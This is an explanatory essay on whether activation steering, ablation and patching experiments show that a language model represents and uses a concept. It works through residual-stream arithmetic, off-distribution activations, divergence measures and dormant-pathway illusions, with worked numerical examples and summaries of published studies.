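# Whether steering and ablation experiments reveal a concept in a language model or only damage the model

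## How steering and ablation work, and what they are taken to show

Steering and ablation change a language model's internal state while it runs. Steering adds a vector to that state, and ablation removes one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use both to test ideas about concepts by looking at how the model's text changes. Suppose that adding a certain vector makes a model write gloomier film reviews, and that removing it makes the model worse at telling good reviews from bad. The vector may well stand for sentiment and the model may well use it, but that conclusion does not follow from these two observations alone. To see why, one has to know what the operations do to the numbers inside the model.

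### The residual stream and its directions

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, typically with thousands of entries. It updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back, so that the vector works as what *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel shared by all the components. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as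 a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector the token starts with, and the other terms are what each layer has added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. An intervention is any change a researcher makes to these activations during a run. For example, a researcher can add a vector after layer 13, just as a layer does, and the later layers then compute from the sum.

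A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space, written v̂. The linear representation hypothesis proposes that a concept lies along a direction, and that the projection h·v̂ (multiply matching entries and add up) measures how strongly the concept is present. There is no reason to expect a concept to sit in a single entry, such as entry 512, because nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic singles out individual entries. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. They find good support for the weak version and list several counterexamples to the strong one. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

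### The two operations

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation in the broad sense means removing a component's output, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Directional ablation is narrower and removes only the part of the activation that lies along one direction:

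h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and steering. Let h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0). The projection h·v̂ is 3, so directional ablation subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Steering along v̂ with α = 10 adds (10, 0) and gives (13, 4), which increases the vector's length from 5 to √(169 + 16), or about 13.6.

Both operations leave the second entry at 4, but steering can still shrink it indirectly, because transformers normalise the residual stream before each part of a layer reads it. The layer equations in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) show this step. If normalisation brings (13, 4) back to length 5, the layer receives roughly (4.8, 1.5), and the second entry has lost more than half its size. As α grows, the rest of the activation shrinks towards zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov,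 Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this limit for a transformer, showing that at very large α the next-token probabilities depend on the vector and no longer on the prompt.

Directional ablation is steering with a strength that the activation itself determines, here α = −3. It can never move the state by more than the component already there, whereas steering can move it any distance. The formulas don't show whether ordinary text would ever put the model in a state like (0, 4) or (13, 4).

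### Where directions come from

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, each example is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that does not. The steering vector is the average difference in the residual stream at that letter:

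v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

where D is the set of examples, p the question, c⁺ and c⁻ the two answers, and a(·) the activation at the chosen layer. The researchers then add a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, on questions about corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself), the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and fell to 0.45 with −1. For sycophancy the same procedure did little, and the multiplier of +1 moved the score slightly the wrong way, from 0.63 to 0.60.

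The averaging isolates whatever differs on average between the two sets, which may include more than the direction of the behaviour, as Panickssery and colleagues describe it. Their plots show the activations always separating by answer letter, A or B, and in the later layers by behaviour as well. Averaging cancels the effect of the letter only if the behaviour is matched to A about as often as to B. When the pairs are less closely matched, more unrelated differences can remain in the result. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, lexical overlap, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sides of a contrast.

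A linear probe gets its direction from a classifier. One trains a logistic regression to predict from activations whether the concept is present, and takes its weight vector, scaled to length 1. Sparse autoencoders start without any concept in mind. They learn to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few may be active at once. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the usual training objective, in which φ encodes, ψ decodes and λ sets the pressure towards few active entries:

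minimise E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

After a dictionary is trained, a person or another model names an entry by describing what the texts on which it is active have in common. Different dictionaries can score about equally well on the training objective, so a low loss does not prove that the entries are the units the model uses.

Different methods for finding a concept's direction sometimes give similar results. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. The mean-difference and logistic-regression directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.73, and none of the five had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

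### Activation patching

Patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a vector or choose a strength. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the second prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP layer. They then run the first prompt with the saved output substituted at that layer, and check whether the model has become more likely to answer "Paris" rather than "Rome". The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so a change in the answer suggests that the patched activation carries the landmark's identity.

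The procedure has two versions. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations in the opposite direction, to find which ones break it.

One can also patch along a single direction. If h_s is the activation from the other run, the formula is h' = h + ((h_s − h)·v̂)v̂. With h = (3, 4), v̂ = (1, 0) and h_s = (−2, 7), the result is (−2, 4). Tigges and colleagues did this for sentiment in the model Pythia-1.4b, using pairs of reviews with opposite verdicts. At the best layer, patching along the mean-difference direction flipped the predicted sentiment in 82% of templated toy reviews but only 17% of real ones from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A direction optimised for patching flipped 100% of the toy reviews and 54% of the real ones, and a random direction flipped under 1% of either.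 In a separate test on the Treebank, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. This is about as strong as evidence from such experiments gets.

### Control, representation and use

A single experiment of this sort often serves to support three different claims:

- control: the vector changes the behaviour;
- representation: the vector stands for the concept inside the model;
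- use: the model relies on the vector in ordinary operation, when nobody is intervening.

A steering experiment measures control over a model's behaviour, and that control may hold only on average. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual samples moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

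Researchers so often infer that a model represents a concept from being able to steer it that the inference can go unnoticed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by saying that steering vectors can control honesty, among other traits, and that this suggests the model encodes such properties in roughly one dimension. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) makes the inference through an explicit test. It removes one concept's component from an image's activations, adds another concept's vector, and takes the success rate as an indicator that the vectors are functionally relevant directions. Joshi and colleagues object that such success identifies only a "control handle". Saying that the model represents honesty means that the vector corresponds to an internal variable through which the model's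 computation runs, and a vector can change behaviour without corresponding to one. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, including verbs such as "encodes", rather than to bad results. That seems to me the right charitable reading, but it does not help readers who take such verbs at face value.

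The vectors that steer a model most strongly can also differ from those that best represent a concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two kinds of vector for the same concepts. Function vectors raise the probability of the expected answer more than concept vectors do, but the effects of concept vectors are more consistent when the format changes from open questions in English to French or to multiple choice. If representing a concept means representing it regardless of format, concept vectors are the better representation here, despite their weaker effect on the answer.

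Whether the model uses a representation is a separate question. A probe may read a property from the activations even if no later layer uses it, and a steering vector may change an output that the model normally produces through a different mechanism. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that there is currently no technical means of identifying a model's true latent representation of a behaviour, so researchers cannot check their candidates against it.

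### From injection to sufficiency, from ablation to necessity

Two inferences carry most of the weight in this literature. The inference from injection runs as follows.

1. Adding αv to the activations increases behaviour B on the prompts tested.
2. The addition puts the model in the state it would be in if concept C were present, and changes nothing else that bears on B.
3. The effect comes from v as the carrier of C, and not from something else mixed into v.
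4. So activity along v is sufficient for C's effect on B, and v represents C.

The inference from ablation has the same shape.

1. Removing the component along v̂ reduces B.
2. The removal takes away information about C and leaves the rest of the computation in working order.
3. Without the intervention, the model would have produced B by way of that component.
4. So the component is necessary for B, and the model uses it.

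In each case, only the first premise is an observation. The others are assumptions about what the intervention did, and the experiment doesn't test them.

Sufficiency and necessity are also independent, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits. If a component C fires only when both A and B do, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary without being sufficient. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A changes nothing because B still works. A researcher who ran only the ablation on this second circuit would conclude that A does not matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore credits a circuit only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even this pattern leaves the second premises open if both interventions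 disturb the model in unintended ways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, warns that patching, especially zero ablation, can produce activations outside the model's normal range.

The third premise of the injection argument implicitly assumes that only one direction produces the observed effect, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) dispute in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector αv to an activation changes the output logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + cv₀ has the same effect as v to first order for any number c, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors is the model's own direction.

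Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a contrastive sentiment vector and the first principal component of the same activations pointed in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the outputs differed by an effect size of only 0.19, which they count as negligible. But that figure compares the two vectors' outputs with each other, not with the unsteered model's, so it could also be small because neither vector did much. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so it is odd to expect one to steer consistently in a particular direction. Braun and colleagues provide stronger evidence. CAA vectors that they trained on the same samples with different prompt formats steered about equally well on average, though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

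### Four rival explanations

When an intervention does change the behaviour in the expected way, at least four explanations compete with the one the experimenter had in mind.

- Damage: the intervention impairs the model broadly, as when *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports incoherent text at excessive steering factors, and the behaviour under test changes along with much else.
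- A dormant pathway: the altered activation switches on a route to the output that ordinary inputs leave inactive, which can produce what Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call misleadingly confirmatory behaviour.
- A shift towards certain output words: the vector raises the scores of particular tokens through the unembedding, the quantity that according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) governs the steering effect, without engaging the concept those words express.
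- Overlap with another direction: the vector has a component along some other concept, which is hard to avoid in a model with more concepts than dimensions, since interference vanishes only in the ideal case of orthogonal directions that *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes.

All four explanations are compatible with control, because the vector did change the behaviour. They bear on representation and use, to a degree that varies between experiments. Damage is a serious worry for ablation, because the predicted result is a failure and a damaged model fails at most tasks. It is a weaker explanation when a model starts writing fluent, gloomy reviews in response to steering. But on a test with two possible answers, a damaged model will sometimes give the answer the experimenter hoped for.

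## Internal states the model never produces by itself

The arguments from injection and from ablation both assume that the altered model is in a state it could have reached on ordinary inputs. If it isn't, the state is an off-distribution activation, meaning one that ordinary inputs would almost never produce. A finding about the altered model applies to the unaltered model only if the later layers process the new state as they process natural ones. Training shaped how those layers respond only to states that text produced, so they may respond to other states in any way, including one that happens to look right.

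Grant and colleagues define divergence separately for each class of input. Let S_K be the set of activations that a layer produces on inputs of class K, such as gloomy reviews. An intervention meant to produce an activation of class K is divergent if the altered activation ĥ lies outside S_K. An intervention can therefore be divergent even if the layer produces ĥ on inputs of another class.

### Exact matches and near misses

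Steering almost never meets the demand for a reachable state if that demand is taken literally. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space. For a steered activation to match one that a prompt produces, adding the vector to one of these points would have to land exactly on another. This has probability zero over the random weights from which training starts, both for random vectors and for the difference-of-means vectors that researchers normally use. One could build a vector to force a match at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

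They also ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at each position in turn. On three small models, it recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, so steering had not moved the model into the state that some other text would produce.

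The theorem concerns whether steered activations exactly equal natural ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close they come. A change of one part in a million takes an activation out of the set of reachable states as surely as a huge change does, but nobody thinks such a small change would spoil a result. The gap is serious because judging an experiment requires some idea of how far the steered activations are from natural ones.

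### Patching two natural states together

Activation patching looks safer than steering, because every number it inserts comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues prove that the combination can be unnatural all the same. Let the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c in two dimensions. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and build a patched activation ĥ from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its displacement from the centre is (u₁, v₂), so

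‖ĥ − c‖² = u₁² + v₂²

Patching can produce an activation longer than r even though the vectors u and v each have length at most r. For example, if u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), taking the first coordinate from u and the second from v gives the patched activation (r, r). Its length is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% greater than the maximum length of a natural state.

Less extreme pairs can also produce a state outside the disc. With r = 5, u = (4, 3) and v = (3, 4), the patched displacement is (4, 4), which has length 5.7. Swapping the roles of the two states gives (3, 3), which has length 4.2 and is inside the disc. If natural states are spread evenly over the disc, a random pair lands outside about one time in ten. Repeated patching will therefore eventually produce unnatural states, although most single patches in this example do not.

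The general version of the proof shows that such patches always produce a state within the original set exactly when that set is a Cartesian product, meaning that any value found in one coordinate can occur together with any value found in another. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property, which excludes balls, ellipses and tilted rectangles. Some non-convex sets also have it, such as the four corner points of an upright square. The same reasoning applies to patching along learned directions, with the box aligned to those directions. If two properties constrain each other in natural text, some combinations of their values never occur, and patching will eventually create one.

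### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues then looked for divergence in three interventions on real models: adding a difference of means (mean-difference patching), substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction for the activation, and Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search). DAS learns a rotation of the activation space in which a hypothesised variable has its own coordinates, and swaps those coordinates between two runs.

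| Intervention | Model | Natural activations used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct, all layers | those of the condition the patch imitates, from 100 contexts and 4 token positions |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations |
| Boundless DAS | a 7B model based on Llama | 1,000 activations |

Grant and colleagues compared the natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one sample must move to turn it into the other. If the natural activations sit at 0 and 2 on a line and the altered ones at 1 and 5, the smallest average comes from moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, which gives a distance of 2. Two natural samples also differ somewhat, so they computed the distance between natural samples as a baseline. The distance between the natural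 and altered activations exceeded this baseline for all three interventions.

They found this divergence in methods with high behavioural accuracy, meaning that the patched model usually gives the answer the patch is meant to produce. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the states are natural. They add that divergence alone does not make the methods invalid.

A higher earth mover's distance does not prove that any single activation is abnormal. A thousand copies of one natural activation would be far from a varied natural sample, even though each copy is natural. Grant and colleagues also report measures that apply to single activations, such as an activation's distance from a flat surface fitted through its nearest natural neighbours, and the estimated density of natural states at its location.

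In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. In Llama 8B, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 6.91, while the distance between two samples of real activations was 2.60. In the 1B model, these distances were 1.99 and 0.22.

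### Harmless and pernicious divergence

None of these distances settles whether a conclusion suffers, because many changes to an activation make no difference to what the later layers compute. Write ψ for the computation that follows the intervention and X for a set of activations. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Divergence along a vector in this set does not undermine claims about the output of ψ, because the output stays the same. When ψ is a single weight matrix W, a vector v is in the set if Wv = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath's vector v₀, which can be added to a steering vector without changing its effect, satisfies this condition to first order.

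Divergence is pernicious when it produces its effect through a dormant pathway. It is also pernicious when the shift looks inert in the contexts tested but changes behaviour in others. An example from the appendix shows how convincing the result can look. A layer computes a score

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the model's decision depends on the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision rests on h₃ and h₄. Let state A be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and let state B be (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Now patch only h₂ from B into A. The result is (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The model has switched to B's decision, with exactly B's score, as one would expect if h₂ carried the decision. In natural runs h₂ has no influence on it at all. Grant and colleagues think such perfectly balanced weights are unlikely in practical models, so the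 example demonstrates a possibility and says nothing about how common it is.

This patch proves that setting h₂ can control the decision, even though it creates an unnatural state. But it is misleading evidence for the claim that the model uses h₂ to decide.

Whether a shift within the null-space is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. Adding (0, 0, 2, −2) to state A gives (1, 1, 3, −1) and leaves y at 1, which is harmless to any claim about y. But a researcher measuring how much h₃ contributes to the score would now get 1.5 instead of 0.5. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that no single list of harmless divergences can serve every claim.

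When the null-space is the right standard, they propose a practical check. The experimenter finds the natural activations nearest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part of the altered activation that lies outside this surface as v. The experimenter then adds v to many natural activations and tests whether the output moves by more than a small tolerance. Because the check covers only the activations tried, it would miss a shift that affects the output only in other contexts.

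### A training loss for natural patches

Boundless DAS has to learn its rotation anyway, so one can train it to prefer rotations whose patches look natural. This is the purpose of the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should leave variable P with the value p and variable Q with the value q. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs on which both variables have these values, averages them, and calls the average h_CL. The loss rewards patched activations that lie near this average and point the same way:

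L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Grant and colleagues added the new loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual loss, which rewards the predicted behaviour. They kept the language model's parameters fixed. In the 7B model, giving the new loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance, while accuracy held steady or perhaps rose slightly. Other rotations produced the same behaviour with less divergence, so some of the divergence had evidently been unnecessary. The experiment did not overturn any claim about how the 7B model works.

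The synthetic tasks give more direct evidence about the harm from divergence. The researchers built artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, trained a small network to sort them into ten classes, and applied a version of the loss only to the meaningful dimensions. With this loss, the earth mover's distance along those dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 under the behavioural loss. Accuracy was above 99% with both.

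Grant and colleagues then trained rotations on one cluster of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Rotations trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence correlated with lower accuracy on the unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73). This is the paper's best evidence that divergence is harmful, but the runs include three kinds of training, and other differences between them may explain some of the correlation. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence lowers but does not eliminate the risk of a dormant pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

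### Steering that follows the natural states

Several methods from 2026 apply the same idea to steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the averages formed a ring in the order of the week. A straight line between two days crosses the middle of the ring, where no natural states lie. Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along that line with steering along a curve fitted through the averages. Both routes start and end at the same natural averages and differ only in between.

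Along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some of the tasks, unrelated tokens became more probable near the midpoint of the line than any single answer. The researchers added up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from natural ones along each route. For weekdays the total was 0.93 on the line and 0.34 on the curve, and for a task about ages it was 13.49 and 5.21. Over four tasks, the total was on average 2.8 times as large on the line as on the curve.

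They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The path they found for weekdays was much closer to the ring than the straight line was (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42).

The path of an intervention can change the conclusion drawn from it. Because of the path used, the straight-line results alone might have led a researcher to infer that the order of the days plays no part in how the model gets from Monday to Thursday. Fitting a curve, however, requires concepts whose order the researcher already knows. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) aims to remove this requirement by learning the surface from unlabeled data, and it evaluates its results with the same measure of output naturalness. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering also took a model's predictions far from the target distributions, while a fitted curve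 kept them much closer.

Another approach limits how much steering changes an activation's length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) rotates each activation in small steps that keep it on a sphere, and includes a gate that can weaken the edit. The rotation prevents stretching like that in the earlier example, where the vector (3, 4) went from length 5 to 13.6. The resulting state may still be unnatural, because an activation of ordinary length can point in a direction that no text produces.

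A more general remedy is to repair the activation after steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the damage from strong steering with a "validity decay" factor, which grows as the activation moves away from the region where natural activations concentrate. If that description is right, bringing the activation back should restore some of the lost fluency. Luo and colleagues tried this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples. They trained it on a billion residual stream activations. After steering, they add noise to the activation and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result lies closer to natural activations and, they argue, keeps the meaning that steering gave it.

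They tested the repair on 500 random directions from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 8B. A language model graded the output for fluency and for how well it matched each direction's written description. At equal fluency, the repaired activations produced text that matched the descriptions better. These results suggest that when steering along a direction named "scientific testing" produces repetitive nonsense, the name is sometimes right and the off-distribution activation is causing the nonsense.

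The repair is also an intervention, so some of the improvement may come from what the diffusion model adds. The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately, so its output can be natural on its own but not fit the preceding text.

### Steering at its natural size

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked what happens if steering moves the activation no further than the natural change would. They gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task. Qwen turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English words into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so they no longer demonstrated the task. The steering vector was a function vector, built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on the intact prompts. Adding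 it to a run on a shuffled prompt should restore the task.

The table gives each intervention's gain in the score of the right answer as a fraction of a reference gain. The reference gain comes from replacing the final token's activation with its value from the intact prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later one. This is in effect the gain from having the intact prompt, because the final token's activation at the last layer alone determines the next token.

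| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Same vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Intact prompt's activation, at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of a natural change, it had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from the intact prompt also had almost no effect. Both should have worked if the vector steered the model by recreating the state the model normally has at that point. So a researcher who took the successful steering as proof of such a state would have been wrong about both models.

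The result covers one token position and one task and layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The natural task information may sit at other positions or build up over several layers, and a patch at a single site would then miss it. Shih and colleagues make no claim about how often steering in general depends on such large vectors.

### Learning from unnatural states

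Moving a model's internal states outside their natural distribution is not in itself an error. Someone who steers a model towards shorter answers needs a vector that works without bad side effects, whether or not text could have produced the same state. Mishra and colleagues accept steering as evidence of control, but object to inferring the model's ordinary mechanisms from it.

Unnatural states can also help explain how a model works. Grant and colleagues point out that a researcher may want to push a model along a supposed null-space to check that the output stays the same. Unnatural states can also separate properties that occur together in natural text. If formal wording and long sentences always appeared together, for example, only an unnatural combination could show which one a behaviour depends on.

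Shih and colleagues created an unnatural state that does reveal how a model computes. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the bit appears, the researchers changed its internal representation to the opposite value but left the written token alone, so the two disagreed. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited bit.

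The edit gave the target next state on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random subspaces. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. A vector that merely favoured one answer could not have caused this. In the first version, a function vector also gave the target next state on 64% of items, but it was a very different edit, since at most 13% of its energy was in the subspace that holds the bit.

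The test works because the rules of the task determine what the model should write after every possible edit. No such rules determine what it should write after someone adds a steering vector for sentiment or honesty.

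## Interventions that switch on an unused pathway

The balanced-weights example depended on a coincidence, because h₁ and h₂ had to cancel exactly on every natural input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can switch on a dormant pathway without that coincidence. The model needs one direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but stays constant on natural inputs. When a patch is made along their sum, variation in the first direction changes the activation along the second, which changes the output.

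### A network with three neurons

Their smallest example takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, and combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output always equals the input x. The neuron h₁ holds a copy of x, but its output weight is zero, so changing h₁ does not affect the output. The neuron h₂ has a large output weight but is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

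Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5.

| What is patched | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two states have projections 1/√2 and 5/√2 on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch multiplies the difference, 4/√2, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0). The 2 added to h₁ has no effect, and the 2 added to h₂ counts double, so the output rises by 4. For any pair of inputs, the patch gives the same output as patching h₃. But h₃ keeps its old value, and the whole effect comes through h₂, which is 0 for every input without the patch.

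Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant if swapping in values from other natural inputs barely changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change it.

### Name position in GPT-2

Real transformers have many disconnected directions inside their MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. W_out therefore has a null-space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which it maps to zero. Activity in those dimensions can vary with the text without affecting the MLP's output.

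Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then names John a second time as the giver of a bottle of milk, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to avoid that name and copy the other. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but the earlier work had found no significant contribution from it.

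The researchers used DAS to learn a single direction in that MLP's hidden activations at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model output "John". They measured success by the fall in the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. A fall of 100% means the two names score the same. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which every signal at that token must pass through.

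| What is patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its row-space part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The rows correspond to their diagnostics. Any direction in the MLP is the sum of a part in the null-space of W_out and a part in the row-space, at right angles to it. If the direction carries the name order in ordinary runs, discarding the null-space part should barely change the effect, since that part cannot affect anything later in the model. In the MLP, discarding it removed most of the effect. Patching the whole activation should also work, since it copies everything the layer computed about the name order, but it slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

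The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something that follows, so for this column Makelov and colleagues defined the row-space as the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to compute where they attend. The learned direction was also close to the one that most changes these heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78).

Two further results are evidence against the MLP having a hidden representation of name order. Its output barely differed between the two orders before the patch but differed strongly afterwards. And when the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence about what the layer learned in training. One can exist whenever a signal passes the MLP in the residual stream, the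 signal leaves traces in the MLP's hidden values, and the matrix W_out can write along the signal's direction. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

A similar pattern appeared for facts. In the larger GPT2-XL, patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the direction's null-space part was removed, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. Small edits to the MLP's output weights, W_out, can work in nearly the same way as these patches. This would explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not appear to store it. Such an edit may work well, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

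### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the effects given that name are ordinary facts about distributed representations. Natural inputs also vary along null-space directions, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a null-space part, and they see no reason to count that part against the direction.

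They support this with the three-neuron network. The null-space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) contains every vector (a, b, c) with 2b + c = 0. The direction of the true neuron, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the row-space part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect, so by this test the neuron counts as an illusion even though it does carry the input.

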